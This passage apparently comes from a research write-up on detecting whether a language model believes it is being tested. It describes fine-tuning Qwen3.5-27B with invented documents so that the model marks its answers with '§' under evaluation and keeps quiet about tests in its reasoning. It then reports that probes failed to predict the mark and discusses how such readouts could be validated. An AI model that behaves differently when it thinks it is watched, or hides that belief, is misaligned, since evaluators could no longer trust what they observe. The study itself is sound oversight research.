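To get a label from the model itself, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the symbol when the system message told the model that it belonged to this family.

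| Prompts | No mention of a test | System message announces a test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 |

The researchers then tested whether readouts built on the original model could predict the symbol from the fine-tuned model's earlier states. They tried a method related to the logit lens, ten linear probes, and a language model trained to answer questions about states, but none did consistently better than guessing.

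This is a serious negative result, but the label has problems. In the later training examples, the symbol appeared with benchmark questions and not with real conversations, so the model may have learned partly to mark a format. But announcing a test had a large effect, which is evidence that the symbol is also tied to the idea of evaluation. The fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents a test, which would put probes built on the original version at a disadvantage. Finally, because the model marks its answers, it is not quite what the researchers wanted to study, which was a model whose output shows no sign of the behaviour.

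When a behaviour never appears, researchers have to decide in advance what would count as a correct positive, which depends on what they claim the score means. If the score is a forecast, they can test it by running the same prompt many times. One harmless reply does not disprove a predicted probability of 30 per cent. But if 100 independent runs are all harmless, the true probability is probably below 3 per cent, and the forecast was wrong.

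A claim about an internal condition, such as "the model takes this to be a test", needs an observable consequence. For example, researchers could predict that convincing the model that a conversation is real will change its behaviour more on high-scoring prompts than on low-scoring ones with the same topic and format. A positive reading would count as correct if that prediction held on new prompts, even if the model never mentioned a test. If the model behaved the same on high-scoring and low-scoring prompts under every condition they tried, the researchers would have evidence that its internal states differ, but no grounds for calling that difference awareness.
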